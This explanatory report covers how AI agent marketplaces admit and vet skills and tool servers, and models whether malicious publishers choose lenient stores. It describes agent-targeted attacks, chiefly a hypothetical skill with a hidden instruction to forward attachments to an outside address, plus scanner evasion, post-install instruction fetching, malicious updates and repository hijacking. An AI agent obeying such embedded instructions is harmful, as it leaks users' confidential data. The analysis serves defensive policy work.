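# How AI agent marketplaces vet what they list, and whether bad actors choose the most lenient one

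## Agent marketplaces and how they admit software

An AI agent marketplace is an online service where people find and install AI agents, or add-ons that give an agent new abilities. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems for a user, such as sending messages or running programs. Each marketplace sets its own admission rules, which are the requirements that an item and its publisher (the account that submits it) must meet before the item is listed. Some marketplaces list nearly anything public on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Others run a scanner, a program that automatically labels items safe or suspicious. Few marketplaces use human reviewers.

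A harmful add-on that one marketplace refuses can still reach users through another, and its publisher may learn which marketplace to try. Lawyers use the term forum shopping for choosing the reviewer most likely to approve. Regulatory arbitrage is the broader term for gaining from differences between rule sets, though here private companies write most of the rules. One proposed remedy is shared certification, in which several marketplaces accept a single assessment against common criteria. Whether it would help depends on how harmful publishers choose where to list.

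### What a user installs

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain a new ability. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard two months later, so the same skill now works in many companies' agents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for PDF files. Its main instructions are in a text file named SKILL.md, which refers to a second file on how to fill in forms, and a bundled script extracts a form's fields. According to the Agent Skills project, the agent sees only each skill's name and summary when it starts. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the scripts if the instructions call for them.

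A tool server is a program that offers an agent a set of operations, such as searching a calendar or querying a database. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Some tool servers run on a remote machine and receive only what the agent sends them. Others run on the user's computer, and MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that these have the same privileges as the program that connects to them.

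Installing a skill is even simpler, because the user only has to copy its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The skill then works through an agent that already has access to the user's files, network connection and passwords. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, which are direct instructions to the operating system, and 13% could reach credentials. These figures describe what the skills could do, and only 5.4% of the skills were judged suspicious or malicious.

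A phone app must request access to the camera, and the phone blocks it if the user refuses. Skills have a similar-looking field where the author may list the tools the skill uses. But in at least one major agent, listing a tool only lets the agent use it without asking the user each time, and unlisted tools stay available. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what they could do. Installing a skill therefore resembles running a stranger's program under one's own login, except that the harmful part may be an ordinary English sentence that the agent follows.

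Earlier add-ons could do less than skills and faced stricter checks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A plugin ran on its provider's servers, could perform only the operations it had declared, and went through automated and human checks before publication. Plugins required programming, few developers built them, and OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024.

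### Where users find it

Four kinds of service distribute agents and their add-ons, and they differ in what the operator can do about a harmful item.

ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, hosts the folders that publishers upload and users download. An index instead links to files stored elsewhere, usually on GitHub. The directory skills.sh, which the web-hosting company Vercel runs, is an index. So is the official MCP Registry, which records where each tool server's code can be found and leaves scanning that code to others.

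A company's curated directory lists items that the company has chosen, often for its own agent, but curation can involve little vetting. According to the blog post *skills registry threat models* (2026), such a directory is often one file that names other people's GitHub folders, and its curator looks at the names and descriptions but never at the code.

Users of a messaging platform that allows bots don't install them on their own machines. Each bot runs on its developer's computers and reaches users through an account and a key that the platform issues. The platform may never see the bot's code, but it can cancel the key.

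These services overlap heavily. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces (ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory) and found a substantial fraction in more than one marketplace, mostly because several indexes pointed to the same GitHub folders. Listing one item in several marketplaces at once is called multi-homing, though often the publisher hasn't chosen to do it. For example, skills.sh lists every public skill that ships through its installation tool, whether or not the author asked.

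### One skill, step by step

Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a finance team that installs an add-on to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls to say the add-on has forwarded a confidential attachment. A hypothetical skill of this kind, invoice-sorter, reads invoices in a mailbox, extracts the totals and saves the attachments to a shared drive. Its publisher has also included an instruction for the agent to send a copy of every attachment to an outside address "for backup".

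A marketplace first has to establish who the publisher is. Most accept an account, often on GitHub, as identification. The Model Context Protocol registry lets a publisher use a name only after proving control of the matching GitHub account or web domain. This check stops an attacker from posing as a known accounting firm, but an attacker can still pass it by registering a new domain. Li and colleagues go further, assuming that attackers can publish under any identity, because no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity.

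The publisher then submits the folder. On ClawHub, this means uploading it with a name, a summary and any permissions the publisher chooses to declare. For an index, putting the folder on GitHub may be enough.

Then a scanner reads the item. The main test in OpenClaw's *Security Audits* is coherence, meaning whether the name, summary, requested access and actual contents fit together. An invoice tool may need access to email, but an unexplained outside address doesn't fit its purpose, so a competent scanner should catch invoice-sorter and label it Warn or Malicious. The publisher can evade a scanner that reads only the first ten thousand characters by placing the malicious line after them. A skill can also fetch its worst instructions from a web page after installation, when they won't be scanned.

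Scanners also mark harmless items as harmful. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When they compared 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub projects around them, only 15 still looked suspicious. That count may be too low, since a project can look respectable and still hide something, but the flag rates do not measure how many bad actors each marketplace attracts.

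A human reviewer would ask why a skill that sorts invoices needs to send them anywhere, but few skills get a human review. On skills.sh, items that the automated review judges safe go through with no human involvement, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*.

A marketplace can hide a skill without removing it. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the company hides skills flagged as malicious from search and rankings, but anyone with the direct address can still open a skill's page and install it despite a warning. Agents can also find and install skills without their users, and they choose among them largely by the descriptions publishers wrote.

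A patient publisher could leave the "backup" line out of the first version and add it a month later. The first version would have deserved to pass every check so far. Many indexes serve whatever the GitHub folder contains at installation, so the next user to install the skill gets the new text. Existing users who update get it too, and Li and colleagues point out that the users' original approval still applies because it is tied to the skill's identity, not to the text they approved. A skill can also behave differently without being edited if the outside software packages it relies on change. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on such packages, 99% left at least one free to change version.

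When someone complains about a listing, ClawHub can hide or revoke it and ban the account, under the rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. An index can delete only its link to the software's folder, which remains on GitHub. Under the Model Context Protocol's *moderation policy*, the registry's maintainers mark a removed tool server "deleted" but normally leave its record readable. Each marketplace that copies the registry then decides whether to drop the item.

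A marketplace can notify users directly only if it knows who they are. skills.sh counts installations anonymously, which protects privacy but leaves it without a list of people to warn. ClawHub emails publishers when a scanner blocks a version, but users who installed that version need a message too. Bouzoukas argues that marketplaces should have a duty to send one within a stated time.

The last step is to disable the copies already installed. Revocation can mean blocking new installations or stopping an item where it already runs. Delisting does only the first. By now invoice-sorter is an ordinary folder on the finance team's computers, and it keeps forwarding attachments until someone deletes it. A messaging platform can cancel a bot's key, which stops the bot for everyone.

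### Three claims that sound alike

"Bad actors go to the most lenient marketplace" can mean three things, each of which would leave different traces.

Under forum shopping at entry, the publisher of invoice-sorter compares marketplaces' rules before submitting anywhere and picks the marketplace with the weakest. Evidence for this would be that harmful publishers favour lenient marketplaces more strongly than harmless publishers of similar tools do, or that items appear at a lenient marketplace soon after a strict one rejected them. If harmful submissions instead arrive at each marketplace in proportion to its number of users, bad actors are choosing marketplaces for their audience and the rules matter little.

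Counts of harmful listings cannot show whether bad actors choose lenient marketplaces, because a strict marketplace with few harmful listings may receive just as many harmful submissions and reject them. Answering the question requires a count of submissions that includes rejected ones, which usually only the operator has. The measured rates of harmful listings can also change with the sample. Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 6.6% of their skillsmp sample and 3.6% of their ClawHub sample, although, according to the marketplaces' own documentation, skillsmp scans at installation and ClawHub had no mandatory review before publication. ClawHub's rate was 6.3% until the researchers added more listings, and they decline to rank the two marketplaces.

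Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another marketplace after one tightens its rules or removes items. Testing for it requires the date of that change. If marketplace A starts requiring verified identity in March, harmful submissions should fall at A and rise at marketplace B shortly afterwards, without a matching jump in B's harmless submissions. The evidence is stronger if the harmful submissions at B come from the same people or contain recognisably the same code. Evidence against displacement would include a fall at A with no rise elsewhere, publishers staying at A and learning to pass the new check, or a rise at B that had already begun in January.

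Removal lag is the time a harmful item stays listed in one marketplace after another has removed it, and it can occur without anyone choosing a lenient marketplace. If three indexes have pointed to invoice-sorter since its launch and one drops it, the other two are now the lenient marketplaces, though the publisher has done nothing. The evidence for lag is dated removals of the same item from different marketplaces. Short gaps would count against the claim that lag matters, as would a finding that most harmful items only ever appeared in one marketplace. Matching items across marketplaces is difficult because a publisher can reword the instructions and upload them under a new name, which produces a different file that does the same thing. A study that compares exact files would record a quick removal and miss the displacement.

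The remedies also differ. A shared list of removed items would shorten removal lag but would not stop a publisher from taking something new straight to the marketplace with the weakest vetting.

### Lawful developers who stay away

Honest publishers choose among marketplaces too. A developer may avoid a strict store because it takes a share of sales, reviews slowly, or bars products that compete with its owner's, as a store whose owner sells accounting software might bar an invoice sorter. Safety rules also exclude some lawful software. The MCP Registry's policy excludes hacking tools, which security testers use legitimately. Such tools made up roughly a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat, and the researchers treat whether marketplaces should list them as a policy question.

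A developer who avoids a strict store because of its 30% commission looks the same in the data as a thief who avoids its identity check, since both appear only in the lenient store. A study can separate the two by using harmless publishers of similar items as a baseline. The best cases to study are those in which a store changed its security checks but not its fees or its treatment of competitors.

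## What economic models predict about choosing a lenient store

Economists have mostly studied how lawful applicants, such as a company that wants a technical standard endorsed or a bank that wants a bond rated, choose a reviewer. Their models are still useful for studying harmful publishers, because each one includes the conditions under which an applicant would prefer a lenient reviewer. Some of those conditions hold in agent marketplaces, but several do not.

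### Why a weak applicant may want a strict reviewer

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a game with three stages. First, an applicant whose offering users can't judge for themselves chooses a reviewer. Some reviewers sympathise more with applicants and others more with users. The reviewer then studies the offering and endorses or refuses it, sometimes after demanding changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it.

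The applicant picks the reviewer, but users know which one it picked and how strict that reviewer is, so they give less weight to a lenient reviewer's approval. A stricter reviewer is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more people.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models a user's benefit from adopting an offering, in slightly different notation, as U = s + q + k. The strength s is what everyone can already see about the offering. The quality q is unknown to both the applicant and users until the reviewer discovers it. The concession k is anything the applicant gives up to please users, such as a royalty. Users adopt only if they expect U to be at least zero. The reviewer endorses the offering if U + απ is at least zero, where π is the applicant's profit and α is the weight the reviewer gives to that profit. A reviewer with α =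 0 approves only what benefits users, and a reviewer with a higher α is more lenient.

A made-up example shows why weaker applicants are pushed towards stricter reviewers. Hidden quality, q, is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the profit is 1, and there are no concessions. A fairly strong applicant has s = −0.1, so users need only a little reassurance. It can go to a lenient reviewer with α = 0.9, who approves it whenever q is at least −0.8, which happens 90% of the time. The average hidden quality of approved applicants is then 0.1, just enough to persuade users.

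A weak applicant, with s = −0.4, gains nothing from the same reviewer, because users would ignore the endorsement. The reviewer would approve it whenever q was at least −0.5, so the average quality after approval would be 0.25, and users need an average of 0.4. The applicant needs a reviewer with α = 0.6, who would approve it only 60% of the time but whose approval users would believe. Making a concession, by raising k to 0.1, would let it use a somewhat more lenient reviewer and pass 70% of the time, but would reduce its profit. Lerner and Tirole's general result is that weaker applicants choose more credible reviewers and also make larger concessions.

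If agent marketplaces worked this way, a well-known accounting firm could list a skill in a lenient marketplace and still find users. An unknown publisher whose skill needs access to a mailbox would look for the strictest review it could reasonably expect to pass, or would ask for less access. Forum shopping would do little damage, because users would recognize it. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when an offering is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the offering is attractive. These models also limit how lenient a reviewer can be. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) show that a reviewer is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

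The model has some empirical support. Chiao and colleagues studied nearly 60 standard-setting organisations and found that those friendlier to applicants demanded fewer concessions. This link was stronger in fields with many organisations to choose from. Friendlier organisations also tended to work in more mature technical fields, which the researchers used as a stand-in for attractive standards. These are correlations, though, and the applicants were companies that wanted users to adopt a working technology.

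### When users cannot tell one review from another

In agent marketplaces, the first assumption to fail is that users know how strict each reviewer is. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) drop this assumption in *Label Confusion*. They have in mind environmental labels, for which one website listed 363 schemes, and shoppers could hardly know which were strict. A shopper who sees a label has to guess whether the product is good or the label is easy to get.

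In the simplest case, a product's quality and a label's standard can each fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a label, the shopper's estimate of quality has an average squared error of 1/12. A label whose standard everyone knows halves the error to 1/24, but if nobody knows the standard, the label reduces it only to 1/18. Each label becomes less informative as more are added, because shoppers can't tell the hard labels from the easy ones, so any label proves only that the product met the easiest standard. As the number of labels grows, the information in each falls towards zero.

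If users trust a strict review no more than an easy one, a publisher has no reason to choose the stricter store, where review takes more effort and is more likely to end in refusal.

Agent marketplaces are close to this case. Their scanners flag very different shares of listings, so the absence of a warning means something different in each marketplace, and few users would know that. An agent that picks skills by their descriptions may ignore who reviewed them. Harbaugh and colleagues limit their argument to consumer markets, since professional buyers have good reason to learn what a certificate means. A company's security team that decides which marketplaces its staff may use is a professional buyer, so Lerner and Tirole's model fits it better.

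Users who don't know a store's standards judge it by the reputation of the publishers it lists. Harbaugh and colleagues find that disreputable firms want the labels that reputable firms carry, because reputable firms make a label look serious, while reputable firms avoid labels that disreputable firms carry. A harmful publisher would therefore gain from being listed beside trusted publishers, and the strict store may have more of them.

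A harmful publisher also differs from Lerner and Tirole's applicant because it knows exactly what it is submitting. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) models a seller who knows whether its product is good or bad. A bad seller can copy whatever a good one does at no cost. Reviewers differ in toughness but not in expertise. For example, a soft reviewer might pass every good product and half the bad ones, while a tough reviewer passes half the good products and no bad ones.

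In this model, the seller always chooses either the toughest or the softest test available. It chooses the toughest when buyers start out doubtful and have little information of their own, because passing it is then very persuasive. It chooses the softest when buyers can judge the product fairly well for themselves. A seller with a bad product makes the same choice as one with a good product, even when it will certainly fail, because any other choice would show that its product is bad.

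A harmful publisher might therefore submit to the strictest store even with no hope of passing, but only if buyers notice which test the seller took. If no user checks whether invoice-sorter, the imaginary skill that forwards a company's attachments to an outsider, is listed in the strict store, its publisher reveals nothing by skipping that store. The publisher can then choose a store based only on its chance of passing and the number of people it will reach.

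### Rejections that nobody sees

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains why sellers often apply to the most demanding certifier first and move to less demanding ones after a refusal. Its running example is academic journals, which almost never publish lists of the papers they reject. Readers suspect that papers in lower-ranked journals were rejected elsewhere. This stigma makes authors keener to try the top journal first, which confirms the readers' suspicion.

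Farhi and colleagues include a third grade of quality, "abysmal", that no certifier ever approves. Malicious software belongs in that grade, so the model doesn't cover reviewers who let it through. The order of applications does carry over to agent marketplaces. A publisher that is rejected by the strict store and then applies to the lenient one ends up listed only in the lenient store, just like a publisher that went there directly, so the two can't be told apart from the listings alone.

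Order matters in the model because a seller can approach only one certifier at a time and loses money by waiting. A software publisher, however, can submit to every marketplace on the same afternoon, and can try the same one more than once. Farhi and colleagues describe a banking model by Morrison and White (2005) in which regulators make mistakes, so a bank may get a second chance after a refusal. If a store wrongly passes one harmful submission in ten, and each try is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A scanner is likely to repeat its verdict on the same text, so the attacker would have to reword the item each time.

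Farhi and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure of rejections benefits sellers but leaves buyers less informed about quality. Their model covers sellers whose products buyers would accept, and who respond to disclosure by changing where they apply. The result therefore gives little reason not to share the names of malicious items, which the certifiers in the model never approve.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a bond issuer who asks an agency for a rating, sees it, and then decides whether to pay to have it published, so an agency that proposes a bad rating earns nothing. Some investors understand this, and others take ratings at face value. The agency tells the truth as long as its fee is smaller than the loss it expects from being caught in a lie.

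Having two rating agencies can be worse than having one. Suppose each is honest, is right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the other. A bad bond has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency, but a 36% chance of a good rating from at least one of two, and the issuer can publish only that one. Bolton and colleagues find that competition between two agencies reduces efficiency over a wide range of conditions, and always does so in a version of their model where reputation develops over time. They cite Becker and Milbourn (2009), who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch, a smaller agency, became a stronger competitor. In Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model, ratings become inflated even if every agency is honest, as long as agencies make mistakes, sellers publish only the ratings they like, and buyers don't account for that selection.

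A malicious publisher has an easier task than a bond issuer, because it needs only one approval and users seldom ask what other marketplaces decided. The remedies for ratings shopping apply partly to marketplaces. Bolton and colleagues find that charging issuers before the rating removes an agency's reason to inflate it, but that issuers keep shopping around unless the agency must also disclose every rating it produces. A marketplace that charges nothing for a listing has no fee to lose by refusing an item, though it may want a large catalogue. Publishers can still shop around, and the equivalent of mandatory disclosure would be a record of refusals that other marketplaces could read.

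### Whether a lenient store pays for its leniency

Competition may push stores to be stricter, since a store known for malware should lose users to a cleaner one. The ratings model includes this pressure as the cost to an agency of being caught. However, Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied. A bond default is public, whereas a finance team may never learn that its passwords leaked, let alone which add-on took them or where it got that add-on. Competition on safety should therefore work better against software that visibly breaks things than against software that steals unnoticed.

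Relying on a shared outside certifier can also lead the stricter party to lower its standards. Chopra's *Employer Competition and Certification* models employers who screen applicants using tests sold by a for-profit certifier. The certifier's pricing makes its tests less informative overall and steers applicants towards less selective employers, so the selective ones lower their standards to compete. Hiring is only a loose parallel, but a strict marketplace that outsources its screening could face similar pressure if publishers began to move to other marketplaces.

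The damage from leniency may fall on other stores' users too. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the level of a shared good is not always the sum of the contributions to it. Under his weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level, and under the best-shot rule the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the same distinction to the reliability of computer systems. His example is a city wall, which protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch.

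People are more willing to contribute to shared protection when the weakest contribution sets the level for everyone, because anyone who slacks lowers their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, where the largest contribution sets the level. This would be encouraging for shared standards if every marketplace's security actually depended on the weakest marketplace.

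Agent marketplaces mostly don't fit the weakest-link model, in which everyone's security depends on the least protected point. Someone who installs only from a strict store benefits from its checks whatever happens at a lenient one, and the lenient store's owner doesn't suffer most of the harm its listings cause, so the motive that participants have in experiments on the model is missing. The model fits better when an agent searches every marketplace or a company lets any employee install from anywhere, because one bad skill from the laxest source is then enough to expose a shared drive. For users as a whole, the harm is closer to a sum across stores, weighted by how many people install from each and how long bad items stay up.

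### A worked example

None of these models includes an audience that differs from store to store, or a harmful item that stays up until somebody notices it. A simple calculation can add both. The figures are invented for illustration. An attacker's expected gain from one submission is

p × N × d × v − c

where p is the chance that the item passes review, N is the number of installs a day once it is listed, d is the number of days until the store removes it, v is what each install is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of submitting, such as setting up an account that will survive an identity check. Each install is worth $0.50 throughout.

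| Store | Chance of passing | Installs a day | Days until removal | Cost of submitting | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | $50 | $200 |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | $1 | $1,349 |
| Strict, with a larger audience | 0.1 | 10,000 | 5 | $50 | $2,450 |
| Lenient, with faster removal | 0.9 | 50 | 5 | $1 | $111.50 |

In the first two rows, the lenient store is worth nearly seven times as much to the attacker as the strict one, although it has a twentieth of the installs. Slow removal, more than easy admission, makes the lenient store attractive. If it removed the item after 5 days, as the strict store does, the attacker's gain would fall to $111.50, which is less than the strict store offers. The two stores would be worth the same to the attacker if the lenient one took about nine days to remove the item.

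Bad actors may prefer a strict store if its audience is large enough. With 10,000 installs a day, the strict store is worth more to them than the lenient one, even though it rejects nine in ten harmful submissions. It also leads to more harm, with an average of 5,000 installs per harmful submission, against 2,700 at the lenient store. If a researcher found most harmful installs in the strictest store, the store's size would explain it.

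All four gains in the table are positive, so an attacker who can submit to both stores should do so, even if the second submission adds only $200 to a gain of $1,349. When submitting is nearly free, an attacker lists everywhere, so finding the same item in several stores is not evidence that anyone compared their rules. Attackers have to choose only when one submission limits another, for example because time is short or verified identities are scarce.

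Sharing removals is meant to close the gap between strict and lenient stores, but it can give an attacker a reason for forum shopping that it didn't have before. Suppose the lenient store copies the strict store's refusals and removals, so that an item submitted to both lasts only 5 days in the lenient one. Submitting to both then brings in $200 from the strict store and $111.50 from the lenient one, or $311.50 in total. If the attacker avoids the strict store, that store has nothing to report, and the item stays in the lenient store for the full 60 days and earns $1,349. With the larger audience, submitting to both brings in $2,561.50, so the attacker accepts the early removal.

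A strict store can also make attacks unprofitable. In the first row, a successful listing brings in $2,500, so a submission that costs $50 is no longer profitable once fewer than 2% of harmful items get through. Raising the cost of a submission to $250 would remove the profit even if the pass rate stayed at 10%. Honest publishers would also bear the higher cost, unless it took the form of something they already have, such as an established company identity.

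The formula leaves out several factors. A popular item attracts more scrutiny, so a larger N probably means a smaller d. One administrator's password may be worth more than a thousand ordinary installs, which would favour a small store that administrators use. Attackers also risk arrest, perhaps more so where the store checks identities.

The model suggests that tightening a strict store can displace attackers who have time to maintain only one listing. Suppose such an attacker has chosen the strict store, which has the larger audience. If that store halves its pass rate for harmful items to 5%, the attacker's gain there drops from $2,450 to $1,200, and the attacker moves to the lenient store, where the gain is $1,349. An attacker already in both stores stays in both, so tightening the strict store reduces harm there without adding any at the lenient one.

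## The admission rules of agent marketplaces and messaging platforms

How much an attacker gains from a lenient marketplace depends on how easily a harmful item gets listed and how long it stays up. Operators' written rules are the first evidence on both.

The first seven rows of the table give the rules of late 2026, except for the skills.sh sign-in rules and the whole SkillsDirectory row, which date from March 2026. The other nine rows give the rules from around the end of 2025. A dash means the position is unclear.

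| Marketplace | Who may publish | Proof of identity | Automated scan | Human review | Checks on updates | Who hosts the files | Removal and notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account of a minimum age | GitHub sign-in | Before release | After reports or holds | Each version scanned | ClawHub | Hides or revokes items, bans accounts, emails publishers | Form for banned accounts |
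| skills.sh | Anyone; listed once users install it | None | By outside auditors | None for items judged safe | – | GitHub | Hides flagged items from search | – |
| SkillsDirectory | GitHub users | GitHub sign-in | More than 50 rules | Moderated submissions | – | GitHub | – | – |
| Model Context Protocol registry | Anyone who controls the name | GitHub account or web domain | Left to others | None before listing | – | Other services | Marks items deleted; copies of the registry decide for themselves | – |
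| OpenAI plugin directory | Verified people and companies | Individual or business verification | Yes | Yes | New package reviewed; servers scanned daily | OpenAI for packages, developer for servers | Removes items that break the rules | Yes |
| Anthropic plugins | Users on eligible paid plans | Write access to the GitHub folder | Each version | Reviewer publishes each version by default | Each version scanned | Source on GitHub | May remove any item for any reason | Once per decision |
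| Anthropic connectors | Users on eligible paid plans | Contact details | Yes | Some items | Ongoing reviews, but tools can change | Developer | May remove any item for any reason | – |
| Microsoft 365 agents | Enrolled partners | Business verification | Yes | Yes | New package reviewed | Microsoft for packages, developer for outside services | – | – |
| Google Cloud agents | Google Cloud partners | Partner enrolment | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
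| Salesforce AgentExchange | Salesforce partners | Partner enrolment | Yes | Security testing | Periodic re-review | Salesforce for packages | – | – |
| AWS Marketplace agents | Registered sellers | Bank and tax details if paid | Software images | Listing review | New images scanned | AWS for images, seller for web services | – | – |
| Slack Marketplace | Any developer | Slack account | – | Yes | Re-review when permissions change | Developer | Can delist | – |
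| WhatsApp business accounts | Businesses | Business verification | Message templates | Some templates | – | The business | Can restrict accounts | Yes |
| Telegram bots | Any user | Phone number | None before release | None before release | None | Developer | Can block bots | – |
| Apple App Store | Paid developer members | Legal identity | Yes | Yes | Every update | Apple | Removes apps | Yes |
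| Google Play | Registered developers | Legal identity | Yes | Some apps | Every update | Google | Removes apps, can disable installed copies | Yes |

### Proof of identity

A GitHub sign-in ties a listing to an account, but anyone can open an account, so ClawHub also sets a minimum account age. An earlier version of its rules required the GitHub account to be at least a week old, while a newer version requires only that it be old enough to pass an upload gate. A minimum age slows down an attacker who has just lost an account, but not one who opened spare accounts a month earlier.

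skills.sh does not ask publishers to sign in at all. As Holzbauer and colleagues describe, it adds a skill when someone installs it with the site's command-line tool and that tool's usage reporting is on. The first person to install it could presumably be its publisher.

Anthropic checks that the person submitting a plugin (a package that can combine skills and tool servers) has permission to change the GitHub folder it comes from. This stops a stranger from submitting somebody else's well-known plugin, but it doesn't establish who the submitter is. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every submission to come from a verified individual or organisation, and the directory shows the verified name. An attacker whom OpenAI has removed needs a new verified identity to return, which is harder to get than a new GitHub account.

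Limits on repeated attempts matter too, because an attacker with enough tries will probably get past an imperfect check. Anthropic lets an organisation create ten submissions in any 24 hours, which alone would allow many tries. But the directory stops scanning a never-published plugin that fails the security scan until the publisher resubmits it, and it accepts each folder only once.

Operators also tell publishers why an item failed. Anthropic shows the category of a failed security finding, if the scan recorded one, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. OpenClaw lets the publisher of a blocked version download the stored scan results. Honest publishers need these explanations to correct false positives, but an attacker can use them to reword a malicious line and try again. Neither operator's rules describe a way to give the explanations only to honest publishers.

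### Hosting and hijacked listings

An index can approve a harmless skill and later send users to a different one, even if the skill's publisher does nothing wrong. If the publisher changes their GitHub username, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but the old username may become available. If an attacker registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the forwarding stops and the index points to the attacker's files. GitHub permanently retires the names of sufficiently popular repositories to prevent this, but less popular ones remain exposed.

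Holzbauer and colleagues tested for this by registering the abandoned usernames and checking whether GitHub would let them recreate the projects, without doing so. They found seven vulnerable projects, which 121 listed skills pointed to, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. Most of the skills had few users, with a median of 25 downloads among those on skills.sh, but one had 2,032. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and so tested only projects with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. They kept the usernames to stop anyone else from taking them.

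ClawHub is much less exposed to this attack because it distributes the files itself, so users download the same file the scanner read. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub stores each release as pending, scans that exact copy, and keeps it out of search and installation until the checks pass. If the checks time out or fail repeatedly, the release stays unpublished.

A marketplace can get most of the same protection while leaving the source on GitHub. Anthropic's plugin directory follows a chosen branch of the publisher's project, scans each new version, and keeps serving the last published version until a new one passes and goes live. CyberAgents Exchange, a registry of security-related agents run by the cybersecurity company Tenable, similarly ties each review to one saved snapshot of the project and requires a new review after any material change, according to Tenable's *Introducing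 the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector*.

A marketplace that hosts files has to store them and takes on some legal responsibility, while an index can grow quickly by listing what is already public. Indexes also go out of date. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills in marketplace indexes that no longer existed in the linked projects.

### What the reviews look for

Li and colleagues wrote that the major community marketplaces don't require a security review before publication. That is no longer true of ClawHub, which added screening in 2026. Some of its rules now compensate for weaknesses in particular scanners. For example, Tencent's scanner can't read compiled Python files, so OpenClaw rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent releases a fix.

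Human review often tests whether a product works. For a plugin with a tool server, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a working test account, five requests the plugin should handle, three it should not, and a video of the plugin in use. These requirements would catch a broken invoice tool. The imaginary invoice-sorter would pass them because it does sort invoices. Whether anyone noticed that it also sent copies elsewhere would depend on the automated checks and the reviewer's curiosity.

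Anthropic automatically checks connectors, which are tool servers that run on the developer's own machines, for policy compliance before listing them. By default, they get a Community label with no deeper review. Anthropic later picks some for a Verified label, and its reviewers run every tool those connectors offer. Anthropic warns users that verification isn't a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards. A Community connector has the same access as any other connector a user approves.

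The agent therefore treats both labels alike where harm occurs. This matters for measuring strictness, because an attacker who wants mailbox access has little reason to seek the Verified label unless users insist on it. Anthropic chooses which connectors to verify, so an attacker couldn't apply for the label anyway.

OpenAI checks changes to remote tool servers more closely. After a plugin goes live, OpenAI scans its server every day, and a new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. If a change to an existing tool's description raises a problem, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved description. That would catch a tool that began asking for a user's password. But the scan reads what the server reports about its tools, not their code, which stays on the developer's machine. It would therefore miss a tool that kept its description but began copying attachments to a second address.

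Tenable's process comes closer to testing behaviour. Its reviewers install an item in an isolated environment and compare its behaviour with its documentation. They also check the owner's history for signs of a throwaway account. Every item gets a baseline review, and only selected high-risk ones get the deeper inspection, which Tenable planned to introduce in September 2026. When Tenable described this process, its registry had little more than 100 listings, compared with tens of thousands on skills.sh, and its description includes no evidence that the method would scale.

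Slack, Salesforce and Microsoft also have people review submissions before listing them, mostly for business customers whose administrators decide what employees can install. On Telegram, a user can create a bot by messaging the official BotFather account, receive a key, and share the bot immediately without prior review. Developers can also avoid Slack's review by distributing an app through a direct link instead of listing it in Slack's marketplace.

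### Anthropic's two scans

In November 2026 the news site Novaknown reported in *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* that Anthropic checks Claude's add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. A ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs to get the check.

Anthropic scans third-party skills and plugins that a company's own members upload, but only on Enterprise plans, according to *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. The scan runs when someone uploads or edits a skill or plugin, and returns pass, warn or fail. A fail blocks the item unless someone with the right permission overrides it. The scan is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before October 2, 2026.

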